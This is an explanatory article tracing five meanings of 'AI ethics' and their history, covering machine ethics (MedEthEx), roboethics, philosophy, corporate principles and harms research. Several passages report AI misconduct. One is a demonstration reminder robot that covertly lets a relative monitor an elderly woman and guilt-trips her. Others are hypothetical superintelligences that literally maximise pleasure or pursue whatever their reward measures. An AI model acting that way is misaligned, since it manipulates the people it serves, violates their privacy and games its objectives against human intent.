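# "AI ethics": the meanings of the term and how they changed from 2004 to 2026

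## Five meanings of "AI ethics" and how to tell them apart

"AI ethics" is a common name for work on moral questions about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds computer systems to do things like recognise faces, translate text or drive a car. The name covers activities so different that the people doing them would struggle to review one another's work. An engineer who programs a robot to behave decently, a company that publishes a list of values and a sociologist who counts wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors can all say they do AI ethics.

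"AI ethics" is ambiguous partly because "ethics" has several meanings. It can mean the standards that guide a person's conduct, duties such as those a doctor owes patients, or a field of study. "AI ethics" can therefore mean the standards a machine has, the duties of the people who make and use it, or the study of ethical questions about AI.

"AI ethics" has five meanings. *Machine ethics* is the attempt to make machines behave acceptably by giving them moral principles or a way to learn them. *Roboethics*, a name that dates from a 2004 symposium in Sanremo, Italy, is the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Veruggio and Operto (2006) wrote in *Roboethics* that they meant the ethics of these people, not any "artificial ethics" inside the robot. The *philosophical ethics of AI* is the branch of applied philosophy that asks what is right in making, using and treating AI systems.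 *Published principles* are lists of values for AI that companies, governments and professional bodies have issued, mostly since 2016. *Harms research* studies bias, discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and other damage from AI systems in use, and who is accountable for it.

| Sense | Object of judgement | Who judges | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | The machine's choices | Computer scientists and philosophers who design the machine's rules | A program that chooses acceptably |
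| Roboethics | The conduct of designers, makers and users | Roboticists, with lawyers and scholars from the humanities | A duty, a code or a map of open issues |
| Philosophical ethics of AI | Practices, policies and ideas such as responsibility | Philosophers | An argument |
| Published principles | An organisation's products and conduct | Usually the organisation itself | A list, and a decision that a product meets it |
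| Harms research | Systems in use and the institutions behind them | Researchers in computing, social science and law, sometimes with the people affected | Evidence of damage, and of who caused it |

People use the term less neatly than these labels suggest. Few say which sense they mean, and some work in two or three at once. The most practical way to tell the senses apart is probably to ask what the speaker would have to produce to be finished, which the last column lists.

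### One robot, five questions

An imaginary robot patrols a shopping centre, filming shoppers and comparing their faces with a file of people the management has banned. The example is plausible, since Asaro noted in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) that robots already worked as guards and sentries. One afternoon the robot films a girl of about nine slipping a toy under her coat.

Machine ethics is about what the robot should do next. It could alert a guard, speak to the girl, follow her to the exit or simply go on filming, and the designer must either decide in advance or find a way for the robot to learn what to do. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor distinguished "implicit" from "explicit" ethical agents. An implicit agent has a sort of virtue built into its hardware or programming. For example, the patrol robot might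 have no arms, so that it cannot grab anyone. An explicit agent processes ethical information to reach a decision, which here would mean weighing the girl's age, the price of the toy and the humiliation of a public accusation. The designer must also consider whom the robot should obey if the manager orders it to block the girl's way and her father orders it to move aside. Asaro opens his paper with a conflict of this kind. Isaac Asimov's fictional "three laws of robotics" of 1942 are little help, because the law that requires a robot to obey human beings does not rank one human being above another.

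Roboethics concerns the conduct of the people who build and operate the machine, including whether the manufacturer tested it around children, whether shoppers know about the cameras, and how long the management keeps the film. Veruggio and Operto list dual use among their concerns, and a system that can find a banned shoplifter can also find a journalist or somebody's former wife. They also ask who is responsible for errors in stored information and how an injured person gets redress. Asaro worries that a rule inside a machine is a policy somebody chose, and that policies shield individuals from having to judge for themselves. The guard who tells the girl's father that "the system flagged her" avoids making that judgment.

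If the accusation is false because the toy was hers, whether the robot can bear responsibility for it is a question for philosophers. Asaro treats moral agency as a continuum. He cites children, like the suspect here, as evidence of a middle ground, since they cannot sign contracts and are not fully responsible for what they do. Present-day robots are near the amoral end of his scale, and he warns against treating them as moral agents too early, because people could then disown what they do through robots. Others are less sure that someone is always responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* discusses the idea that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which neither human nor machine is responsible. One reply is that not every event has a responsible party, and that the real issue may be who bears the risk and who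 benefits.

A compliance officer would instead check the robot against the operator's published principles. These might be the seven requirements that a European Union expert group issued in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. The robot would meet the oversight requirement because a guard confirms every match, and the transparency requirement because a sign hangs at the entrance. Whether it would meet the "well-being" requirement depends a good deal on how generously the officer reads the word.

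Harms researchers would start with the faces that the system misreads, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, point out that a tool may seem fairly accurate for women and still work badly for Black or Asian women, and that a designer who has checked for bias against one group still has to check for bias against others. The researchers would therefore compare false matches by skin colour, sex and age, and then count who gets stopped. Better cameras would not settle whether the robot should be in the shopping centre at all, because even a robot that made no mistakes would still watch everyone there.

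These answers can differ. The robot might treat the girl with perfect tact and satisfy every item on the firm's list, yet mistakenly stop Black shoppers twice as often as white ones. Equalizing the error rates would not resolve the puzzle about responsibility.

### "Ethical AI" and "AI ethicist"

The related phrase "ethical AI" is also ambiguous. It can mean an AI system that is said to meet moral standards, though the standard varies. Moor's scale has four steps, from machines that merely have ethical effects to "full" ethical agents, which can make moral judgements and justify them, as an average adult can. An autopilot that keeps its passengers safe is "ethical" only in the implicit sense. The philosopher Vincent Müller writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that "ethical", as used in industry and policy, is often little more than the new "green". "Ethical AI" also names a movement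 and the company teams that belong to it, such as Google's Ethical AI team, which was named for its task.

An "AI ethicist" is a person whose work is AI ethics in any of the five senses, and companies also use the term as a job title. Its holder may be a philosopher who has never trained a model or an engineer who has never read any moral philosophy. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), contrasts this with clinical ethics and research ethics, older fields with their own standard training and textbooks. AI ethics is only beginning to develop these, so the title is a poor guide to what its holder can do.

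### Roots before 2004

The nearest ancestor is computer ethics, which also began without a name. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 1948 that the new computing machines held enormous potential for good and for evil. His later books discussed unemployment, the duties of computer professionals and robots, but he did not see himself as founding a branch of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, the name came in 1976 from Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia and noticed that his cases changed when computers were involved. Maner proposed a field for ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, he recalled that he could persuade few people that the term made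 sense. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, says Maner's colleague Deborah Johnson probably used the term first, in a 1978 paper. The two accounts may differ only because Maner's course materials did not come out as a book until 1980.

Maner held that computers create wholly new moral problems, while Johnson thought that they give old problems a new twist. Their disagreement matters for AI as well. "Computer ethics" also had more than one meaning. Some writers used it for applying established moral theories to cases involving computers, and others for the professional codes of people who work in computing, so the split between a subject of study and a set of duties is older than the term "AI ethics".

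In 1987, the science writer Mitchell Waldrop advocated the other reading, ethics as something inside the machine. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, and called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He saw an early hint of how this might work in programs by the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell that used a hierarchy of goals to guide their reasoning. Programmers could perhaps write ethical concepts into such a hierarchy, but Waldrop thought the hard part would be defining those concepts precisely.

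A decade later Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, took the opposite view in *Just Another Artifact* (1998). Researchers at meetings in the mid-1990s had talked of machines that would inevitably decide humanity was not worth supporting, and one participant was labelled "conservative" for doubting it. Bryson and Kime attributed both these fears and the matching hopes of immortality through machines to a psychological mistake. They argued that moral obligation depends largely on empathy, and that empathy depends on seeing a likeness to oneself. People regard language, mathematics and reason as distinctively human, so they identify too strongly with a machine that displays a little of any of these. Bryson and Kime thought the real dangers of AI, like those of factories, weapons or political systems, come from carelessness or malice in the people who control it.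 To correct the mistake, they proposed giving people direct experience with AI, for example by having schoolchildren build software portraits of themselves.

Bryson and Kime called their paper speculative, and its examples are dated: a chess computer, a pocket calculator and credit-card programs that pass suspicious purchases to human staff. Conclusions about these do not necessarily apply to systems that act without a person in between. The paper's central shift in focus, from the motives of machines to the conduct of people, does not depend on the examples, and a lot of later work on roboethics and on harms makes the same shift.

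None of this shows who first wrote the phrase "AI ethics". Borenstein and colleagues counted works on Google Scholar with both "AI" and "ethics" (or "ethical") in the title. They found one from 1985, a total of sixteen up to 2003, and 334 from 2019 alone. Because the search matched the words separately, these counts show when interest in the subject grew, not when the phrase first appeared.

### Three attempts to sort the meanings

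Asaro's paper appeared in December 2006 in the *Ethics in Robotics* issue of the International Review of Information Ethics, alongside Veruggio and Operto's. He wrote that "ethics in robotics" might mean the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat robots. He wanted one framework for all three because he saw them as aspects of a single problem, how to distribute responsibility across a group of humans and machines. He recommended legal liability as a starting point. Courts already assign responsibility to corporations, which are not persons in the ordinary sense, and don't need philosophers to agree on a moral theory first. His three-part division fits machine ethics and roboethics well. It also makes the treatment of robots a separate category, while the five meanings include it under philosophy. It has no category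 for companies that assess themselves against their own lists of principles, or for outside researchers who measure the harm, though Asaro observes that a robot that rations scarce medicine enforces somebody's view of social justice.

Müller's encyclopedia entry divides the field by the role that the AI system plays. Systems are *objects* when they are tools that people make and use, and this category covers privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, employment and the effects of autonomy. They are *subjects* when the ethics is meant for the machines themselves, as in machine ethics and the debate over artificial moral agents. A possible future superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is a separate theme. The division works well for the patrol robot, since its face file falls under objects and its treatment of the girl falls under subjects.

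But the division is by topic rather than by kind of work, so an engineer, a philosopher and a campaigner who all deal with bias end up in the same category. Müller also counts a problem as part of AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Theft or killing with AI is therefore not in itself an ethical problem, but the question of when it might be permissible is. This test suits philosophy much better than harms research, where a good part of the work is documenting wrongs that hardly anyone would defend and asking why they continue.

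Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, sorts meanings of "AI ethics" by how the ethics relates to the system. *Ethics and AI* means judging a system's tasks and goals against commitments that exist independently of it, such as human rights, while largely ignoring how the system works inside. *Ethics in AI* means working out how to build the system, from the training data to the finished model, so that it reflects given commitments. *Ethics of AI* means studying how systems and "communal practices" shape each other. Communal practices, a term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, are cooperative activities with their own goods and standards, such as medicine, science or teaching.

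His examples show how much the second and third kinds require. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its maker defended its scores by one measure of fairness (calibration), and the news organisation ProPublica attacked them by another (predictive equality). Anyone who wants to build fairness *in* has to choose between such measures. A widely used American health program shows why context matters. It used past spending on care as a proxy for medical need, and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The proxy works only for people who can get care, and someone who inspected the program alone would easily miss that.

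Ratti's three kinds do not correspond one to one with the five senses. Published principles mostly fall under ethics *and* AI, but harms research appears in all three kinds. Objecting to face recognition in shopping centres on privacy grounds is ethics *and* AI, correcting a lopsided error rate is ethics *in* AI, and studying how the robot changes the work of human guards comes close to ethics *of* AI. The scheme is most useful for identifying the skills each kind needs. Ratti asks for expertise in law and in moral and political philosophy for ethics *and* AI; in AI and the management of organisations for ethics *in* AI; and in applied ethics, philosophy of technology and social science for ethics *of* AI. He concludes that no single AI ethicist can credibly cover all three.

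Ratti's classification also has gaps. It has no category for the teaching of AI ethics, because Ratti regards teaching as a way of passing on the other kinds. It leaves out the question of whether a machine could itself be a moral agent, which occupied Asaro and takes up a good part of Müller's entry. Ratti followed no set method in choosing the literature, so his list of papers illustrates the three kinds but does not show how common each is.

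## Machine ethics, roboethics and the philosophers' field from 2004

Roboethics and machine ethics both took shape in 2004. Early that year, roboticists and humanities scholars met in Sanremo to consider what roboticists owe to other people. That same year, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and their colleague Chris Armen presented *Towards Machine Ethics*, a paper about how machines should behave, at an AI workshop in San Jose, California. Philosophers took up both questions and added several of their own.

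### The case for machine ethics

Mitchell Waldrop had used the phrase "machine ethics" in 1987, but the Andersons and Armen made it a research programme and organised a symposium on it in 2005. Most earlier writers on technology and ethics had studied how people use machines, and a few had studied how people ought to treat them. In both cases, only humans did the ethical reasoning. The Andersons and Armen thought that some machines should now do it too.

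Their main reason was autonomy. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which moves around the room by itself. A machine saves no work if someone has to supervise its every move, so an autonomous one needs safeguards of its own. Designers can build these into a cash machine because they can foresee nearly everything it might do. They cannot do that for a robot that looks after old people, which will have to weigh competing considerations in situations nobody anticipated.

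Many researchers at the time thought machine ethics was science fiction. The Andersons responded by pointing to a manufacturer's demonstration video of a robot that did little more than give reminders. In the video, the robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, makes her show it the empty pillbox and lectures her, while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. When she later sends the robot away because she has guests, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." A machine needs neither consciousness nor much intelligence to behave this way, and the Andersons concluded that concern about the behaviour of machines was overdue. A sceptic could reply that the people who scripted the robot are responsible for all these faults, which is roughly how a roboethicist would see it.

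They also hoped to improve ethics itself, because a philosopher who wants to program a moral theory has to spell out exactly what it requires. The easiest theory to program is act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one with the best total consequences. In the version that counts only pleasure, the program works out a sum for each possible action, over everyone it affects:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

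Intensity might run from −2 for strong displeasure to +2 for strong pleasure. The Andersons thought a machine could follow this theory better than people do, since people estimate when they should calculate, and favour themselves and their friends. But they thought the theory inadequate, because it can justify sacrificing one person for a larger total of pleasure and it ignores what people deserve. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several "prima facie" duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so the Andersons and Armen set out to have a program learn one.

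### How a program learned a rule from ethicists

The program, MedEthEx, advises health workers on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three relevant duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to do no harm (non-maleficence) and to promote the patient's welfare (beneficence). Each action gets a score on each duty. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson explains that −2 is a serious violation, −1 a less serious one, 0 neither a violation nor a satisfaction, +1 a minimal satisfaction and +2 a maximal one.

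The dilemma allows only eighteen possible cases. The researchers gave the program four of them, each with the answer they took to be the consensus among medical ethicists, and made four counterexamples by swapping the right and wrong actions. The program began with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other. It then added and tightened conditions, each a minimum difference between the two actions' scores, until the hypothesis fitted all the correct examples and none of the swapped ones.

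The program arrived at the rule that a refusal should be challenged if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty not to harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to benefit. The rule matched the ethicists' answers in the other fourteen cases.

Three invented patients show what it does. Anna refuses an antibiotic for a life-threatening infection because of an irrational fear of drugs. Ben refuses the same antibiotic because of settled religious beliefs, and fully understands the consequences. Carl refuses a drug out of the same fear as Anna, but it would only clear up a harmless rash a little sooner. The scores are also invented and are listed in the order autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence.

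| Patient | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference (try again minus accept) | Rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | −2, +4, +4 | Try again |
| Ben | +2, −2, −2 | −2, +2, +2 | −4, +4, +4 | Accept |
| Carl | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | −2, 0, +2 | Accept |

Anna's refusal is not fully autonomous because she is afraid, and accepting it would harm her, so the worker should try again. Ben's refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it even though he will probably die. Carl would lose only a small benefit, which is not enough to justify trying again. A small harm would have been enough, which fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

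The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this rule before, and they took it as evidence that machines can help to discover moral principles. The result is neat but small. The fourteen test cases came from the same dilemma as the four examples, and matching the ethicists shows only that the rule agrees with them. A person also has to supply the scores by answering MedEthEx's questions, and the program converts the answers into numbers. It plays no part in deciding that Anna's fear undermines her autonomy and Ben's faith does not, which is arguably the hardest moral judgement here.

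A second program, EthEl, used the same rule to decide when to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered when each dose was due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and the same figures for lost benefit. The scores changed as the hours passed, until the rule favoured a reminder and, if the patient ignored it, a call to the overseer.

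### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The Andersons called EthEl an "explicit ethical agent", the third step on James Moor's scale, because it works from a principle. Moor calls machines on the lowest step *ethical impact agents*. His example in *Philosophy Now* is the robot camel jockey, which reduced the exploitation of child jockeys in Qatar. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is an implicit agent, the second step. Full agents, the top step, differ from explicit agents because they also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

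Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because he thought that full agents might never exist and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". He answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics by comparing it to a chess program, which has no consciousness either but plays well because it gets the right information and processes it well. He took the lack of common sense more seriously, because ethics depends heavily on everyday knowledge, which computers of the time mostly lacked. He therefore expected ethical robots to do well only in limited situations, such as disaster relief. He thought a robot might have distributed help after Hurricane Katrina more fairly and competently than people did.

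The border between explicit and full agents is not entirely clear. The roboticist Alan Winfield tried to place his own robot on the scale in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). It simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses between them by fixed rules for minimising harm. Winfield called it an "ethical zombie" because it can neither choose its rules nor justify its decisions afterwards, but he still counted it as explicit because it reasons about consequences. The Andersons would probably have disagreed. For them the point of an explicit agent is that it can justify its actions by citing a principle, and they thought people would not trust a machine that could not. Winfield's robot does much more than EthEl to predict what will happen, but only EthEl meets that standard.

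### Roboethics and its roadmap

Gianmarco Veruggio coined "roboethics" in 2002, two years before the Sanremo symposium. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, he argues that alarming events or public worry forced researchers in nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science to face the consequences of their work, and that people in many countries demanded that some research be stopped or strictly controlled. He expected robotics to come under the same scrutiny within a few years, and wanted roboticists to think about the ethics before then.

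The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes to ethics in the robotics community. Some researchers regarded their work as purely technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about immediate ethical questions, such as how robots might help elderly people. A third group worried about long-term matters like the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robots differently.

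EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, paid for a project to map the issues. The participants met in Genoa in February and March 2006, and more than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting roadmap. The roadmap covered roughly the next ten years. It treated machine consciousness, free will and emotions as premature for that period, and for the same reasons it dealt only with the ethics of people. It considered other issues more urgent, including military robots used against people who have nothing comparable, terrorism, and implants that enhance the human body. Veruggio and Operto postponed machine ethics rather than ruling it out, arguing that the conditions for building ethics into robots would be missing unless roboethics first became established in society.

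The roboethicists' "premature" and the Andersons' "overdue" referred partly to different things. The roboethicists mainly meant robots with human-like faculties, while the Andersons were concerned about a reminder robot that had none. They did disagree about the remedy. A roboethicist would tell the manufacturer to stop using the robot to spy on elderly women, whereas the Andersons wanted the robot to be able to work out for itself that it shouldn't spy on them.

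The two fields also drew on some of the same people. Veruggio listed four views of what a robot is, from a mere machine to a new species with better morals than ours. He credited the third, that a robot can be a moral agent without having a mind, to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and the fourth, the "new species", to the writer J. Storrs Hall. Floridi and Hall both wrote chapters for the Andersons' 2011 collection, as did Deborah Johnson, one of the founders of computer ethics.

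### The philosophers' field

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a handbook chapter by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, covers the ethics of machines and of their makers, and goes well beyond those two subjects.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with an imagined bank that uses an algorithm to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet approvals for Black applicants have been falling. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a simpler decision tree, an inspector might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that systems that take over social roles should meet the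 standards expected of those roles, which include being open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, and having someone clearly responsible for them.

The chapter then turns to what people might owe to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of silicon or flesh and whether they were born or built. They do not claim that any existing system has moral status. But the principle raises strange questions, such as whether it is more urgent to relieve the pain of a mind on a fast computer if that mind lives through more experience per second than a human being.

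Bostrom and Yudkowsky's last topic is superintelligence. If Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed in it, it would presumably still be defending slavery. A machine that copies its makers' values would also copy their mistakes, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how people could build one that becomes more ethical than its makers. This is a question for machine ethics, but a program like MedEthEx does little to answer it, because it treats the verdicts of present-day experts as correct.

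An advantage of the philosophers' approach is that some of these questions can be studied without a working system. An experiment on a mortgage program, for example, can't show whether being made of silicon affects a mind's moral status. The drawback is that one short chapter ranges from a lawsuit that could happen tomorrow to minds that may never exist, with little guidance on how much attention each deserves.

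Philosophers continue to add new topics. Sven Nyholm, a professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, is writing a short book on authorship. In the interview *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (Miller, 2026), he says that the more of a text AI produces, the weaker a person's claim to be its author. He also thinks it makes no sense to call the AI the author, so some texts will have no author.

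### From "machine ethics" to "AI safety"

Writers on superintelligence used the name "machine ethics" from the start. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) to the 2005 symposium. He argued that human societies have moved towards equality partly because intelligence is spread fairly evenly among people. Machines far more intelligent than any person would end that, he warned, and whoever controlled them could control everyone else. But people can choose the goals of such machines, though they could never choose human nature. Hibbard proposed giving the machines the goal of everyone's long-term satisfaction with life, with priority for the least happy. He also called for a public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, and for international treaties to support that regulation.

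Critics had already objected online that a machine with Hibbard's values might fill the world with smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would surely be better than we are at recognising real people and real happiness. But he seems to miss the worry that a machine could recognise the difference and still pursue whatever its reward measured.

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm made that worry central in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagined an immensely powerful "Golem Genie" that carries out literally any moral theory it is given. It might follow an instruction to maximise pleasure by rewiring human brains so that people do nothing but feel bliss, or one to minimise suffering by painlessly killing everyone. They concluded that human values are too complex for any short list of rules, and suggested looking to what people would want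 if they knew more and thought more clearly.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, shared the worry but rejected the name in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2013). He argued that people have never agreed on a single ethics, so there is no agreed set of rules to install. Nor, he argued, would copying human behaviour help, because people sometimes act immorally and a machine that copied them would too. He therefore wanted machines that are safe by design and obey the law, rather than machines that debate right and wrong. To produce them, he proposed a science of "safety engineering", which would study how to confine a dangerous system and how a system could prove that it remains safe even while rewriting itself.

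The Andersons had answers to much of this. They granted that experts disagree about some ethical questions, but pointed out that experts agree about many others, and recommended keeping autonomous machines out of the disputed areas. They also agreed that ordinary human conduct is too low a standard, and had suggested comparing a machine with a trained ethicist instead. In 2021 the interviewers, citing Yampolskiy among others, raised the charge that a truly ethical machine is unachievable. Susan Anderson replied that machines will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant duties, and that whenever a machine deals with people, some of its possible actions are better than others. If she is right, safety engineering cannot avoid ethics, since an engineer who wants a "safe" reminder robot still has to decide whether overruling a patient counts as harm. Machine ethics was also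 already familiar with the idea of proof, since Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues had proposed in 2006 using formal logic to prove that a robot takes only permissible actions.

For machines with one job, the Andersons probably have the stronger argument. Their defence is much weaker for a system that can act in any domain, because nobody can keep it out of the disputed ones. Even for narrow machines, the boundary between acceptable and disputed domains has moved. The Andersons long held that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake, but Susan Anderson told Anderson and colleagues that she now accepts driverless cars, because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She would let the public vote on what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable.

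The superintelligence writers gradually dropped "machine ethics". Yudkowsky had long preferred "friendly AI". In 2014 the institute that Muehlhauser directed, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a research agenda on "aligning" superintelligence with human interests, and "AI safety" and "alignment" became the usual terms. One likely reason is that machine ethicists mostly asked which principles a machine should follow, while the safety researchers had come to doubt that anyone could make a powerful system follow *any* chosen principle reliably. The Andersons had deliberately avoided superintelligence because they were trying to persuade colleagues that machine ethics was not science fiction.

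### Machine ethics in 2026

Some researchers still use the name "machine ethics". *Machine Ethics* (2024), a tutorial at a leading AI conference, defined the field much as the 2005 symposium had, as work on ethical behaviour by machines towards people and, "in a sense", towards other machines. The *Outreach initiative* of IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, keeps the old division of work, with one line of research on human decisions about designing and using robots and another called "machine ethics".

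Machine ethicists are still a small community, and their questions are close to those of 2005. In November 2026 they met at the University of Manchester for the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR). The programme chair, Louise Dennis, recalled that about five people had attended the first one. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan 2026) describes the tutorial held alongside the workshop. Marcus Pivato discussed what a machine should do when nobody knows which moral theory is right. One idea is to rank the possible actions under each theory, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Radu Calinescu presented a method for turning people's expectations of autonomous systems into precise rules that engineers can check.

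AI companies do related work under other names, and far more people encounter it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The Andersons gave much the same reason for putting principles into machines. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also has a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The shopping-centre robot would need something similar when the manager and the girl's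 father give it opposite orders.

OpenAI calls this work "value alignment", but it fits the 2005 definition of machine ethics well. The methods are very different. MedEthEx had three duties, numerical scores and a rule that anyone can read. OpenAI trains a large neural network towards a long written text and then has to find out how far the training worked. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully live up to the new text. It also compares the approach to the written "constitution" that the rival company Anthropic uses to guide its models. In 2021, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems of this kind, because they learn from unvetted data and nobody can see how they reach their decisions.

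Choosing the examples is difficult under either method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, which he thought solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. MedEthEx also learned from cases with agreed answers, but its designers could keep it away from cases without them. That is hardly possible with a chatbot that people ask about everything.

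## Company principles and research on harms from 2014

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600 million in January 2014, and DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal. This was an early case of a company promising to govern its own AI. That December, computer scientists held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML), about programs that treat people unfairly. It was an early meeting of people who study the harm AI does. People came to call both company self-governance and research on harms "AI ethics", and for some years the two shared people, money and conferences.

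### DeepMind's board and the first lists

The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before Google bought DeepMind. Under the agreement, DeepMind's board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built, and Google could not simply take it over. AGI, which did not exist, meant a program that can do intellectual work as well as a person. Hodson's source was anonymous, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions. The companies did not publish the board members' names, though another source said that all three founders were on it.

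Outsiders knew even less about Google's ethics board in 2014. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether it was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. If Hodson's source was right, the best-known early "ethics board" had more to do with the worries of the superintelligence writers than with bias or privacy.

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which dealt with more immediate matters. Universities and civil-rights groups also joined, and the DeepMind founder Mustafa Suleyman was one of its first chairs. The partnership soon published a list of "tenets". Over the next three years, Microsoft, IBM, Google, Sony and many others issued their own lists, as did governments, professional societies and a federation of trade unions.

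Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 AI ethics guidelines and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Only 14 mentioned sustainability, and six mentioned solidarity. None of the 84 came from an African or South American country. The researchers searched in five European languages, so they would have missed guidelines published only in Chinese.

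Some of this agreement was only in wording. Some documents recommended that organisations disclose their source code, and others their data, their investments or merely the fact that they were using AI. Data protection offices and non-profits favoured audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Depending on the document, responsibility for what AI does lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Few documents explained what to do when principles conflict. For example, a company may want to collect more photographs of dark-skinned people to make its software fairer, while the people in the photographs want more control over their data.

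Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, wrote in VentureBeat (2020) that 74 sets of principles came out between 2016 and 2019. She gives no source, but the number probably comes from the same review. Of the 84 documents in that review, ten date from 2016 or earlier, which leaves 74, including eight without a firm date. Six of those ten are from 2016, so a count that started in that year would be 80. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* had grown to 167 sets of guidelines by April 2024, when the organisation stopped accepting new ones.

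Researchers who studied harms wrote some of these documents. In 2016 they had no obvious reason to choose between studying harm and drafting principles to prevent it. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed include principles for accountable algorithms from the FATML group and three reports from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that became a prominent critic of the industry.

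### The case for principles, and what happened to Google's

A company can adopt principles in months, while a law usually takes years. Employees can also quote published principles to their managers, and legislators can use them as a first draft. The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 refers in its preamble to the seven requirements that the EU's expert group issued in 2019. Some of the bodies that companies set up also influence decisions. Schuett points out in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and that a DeepMind review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

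In early 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's software analysed drone footage. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published its AI principles. Seven were aims, such as being "socially beneficial" and avoiding unfair bias. Google also listed four kinds of work it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything contrary to international law and human rights. The promise not to work on weapons was unusually useful because an outsider could tell whether Google had broken it.

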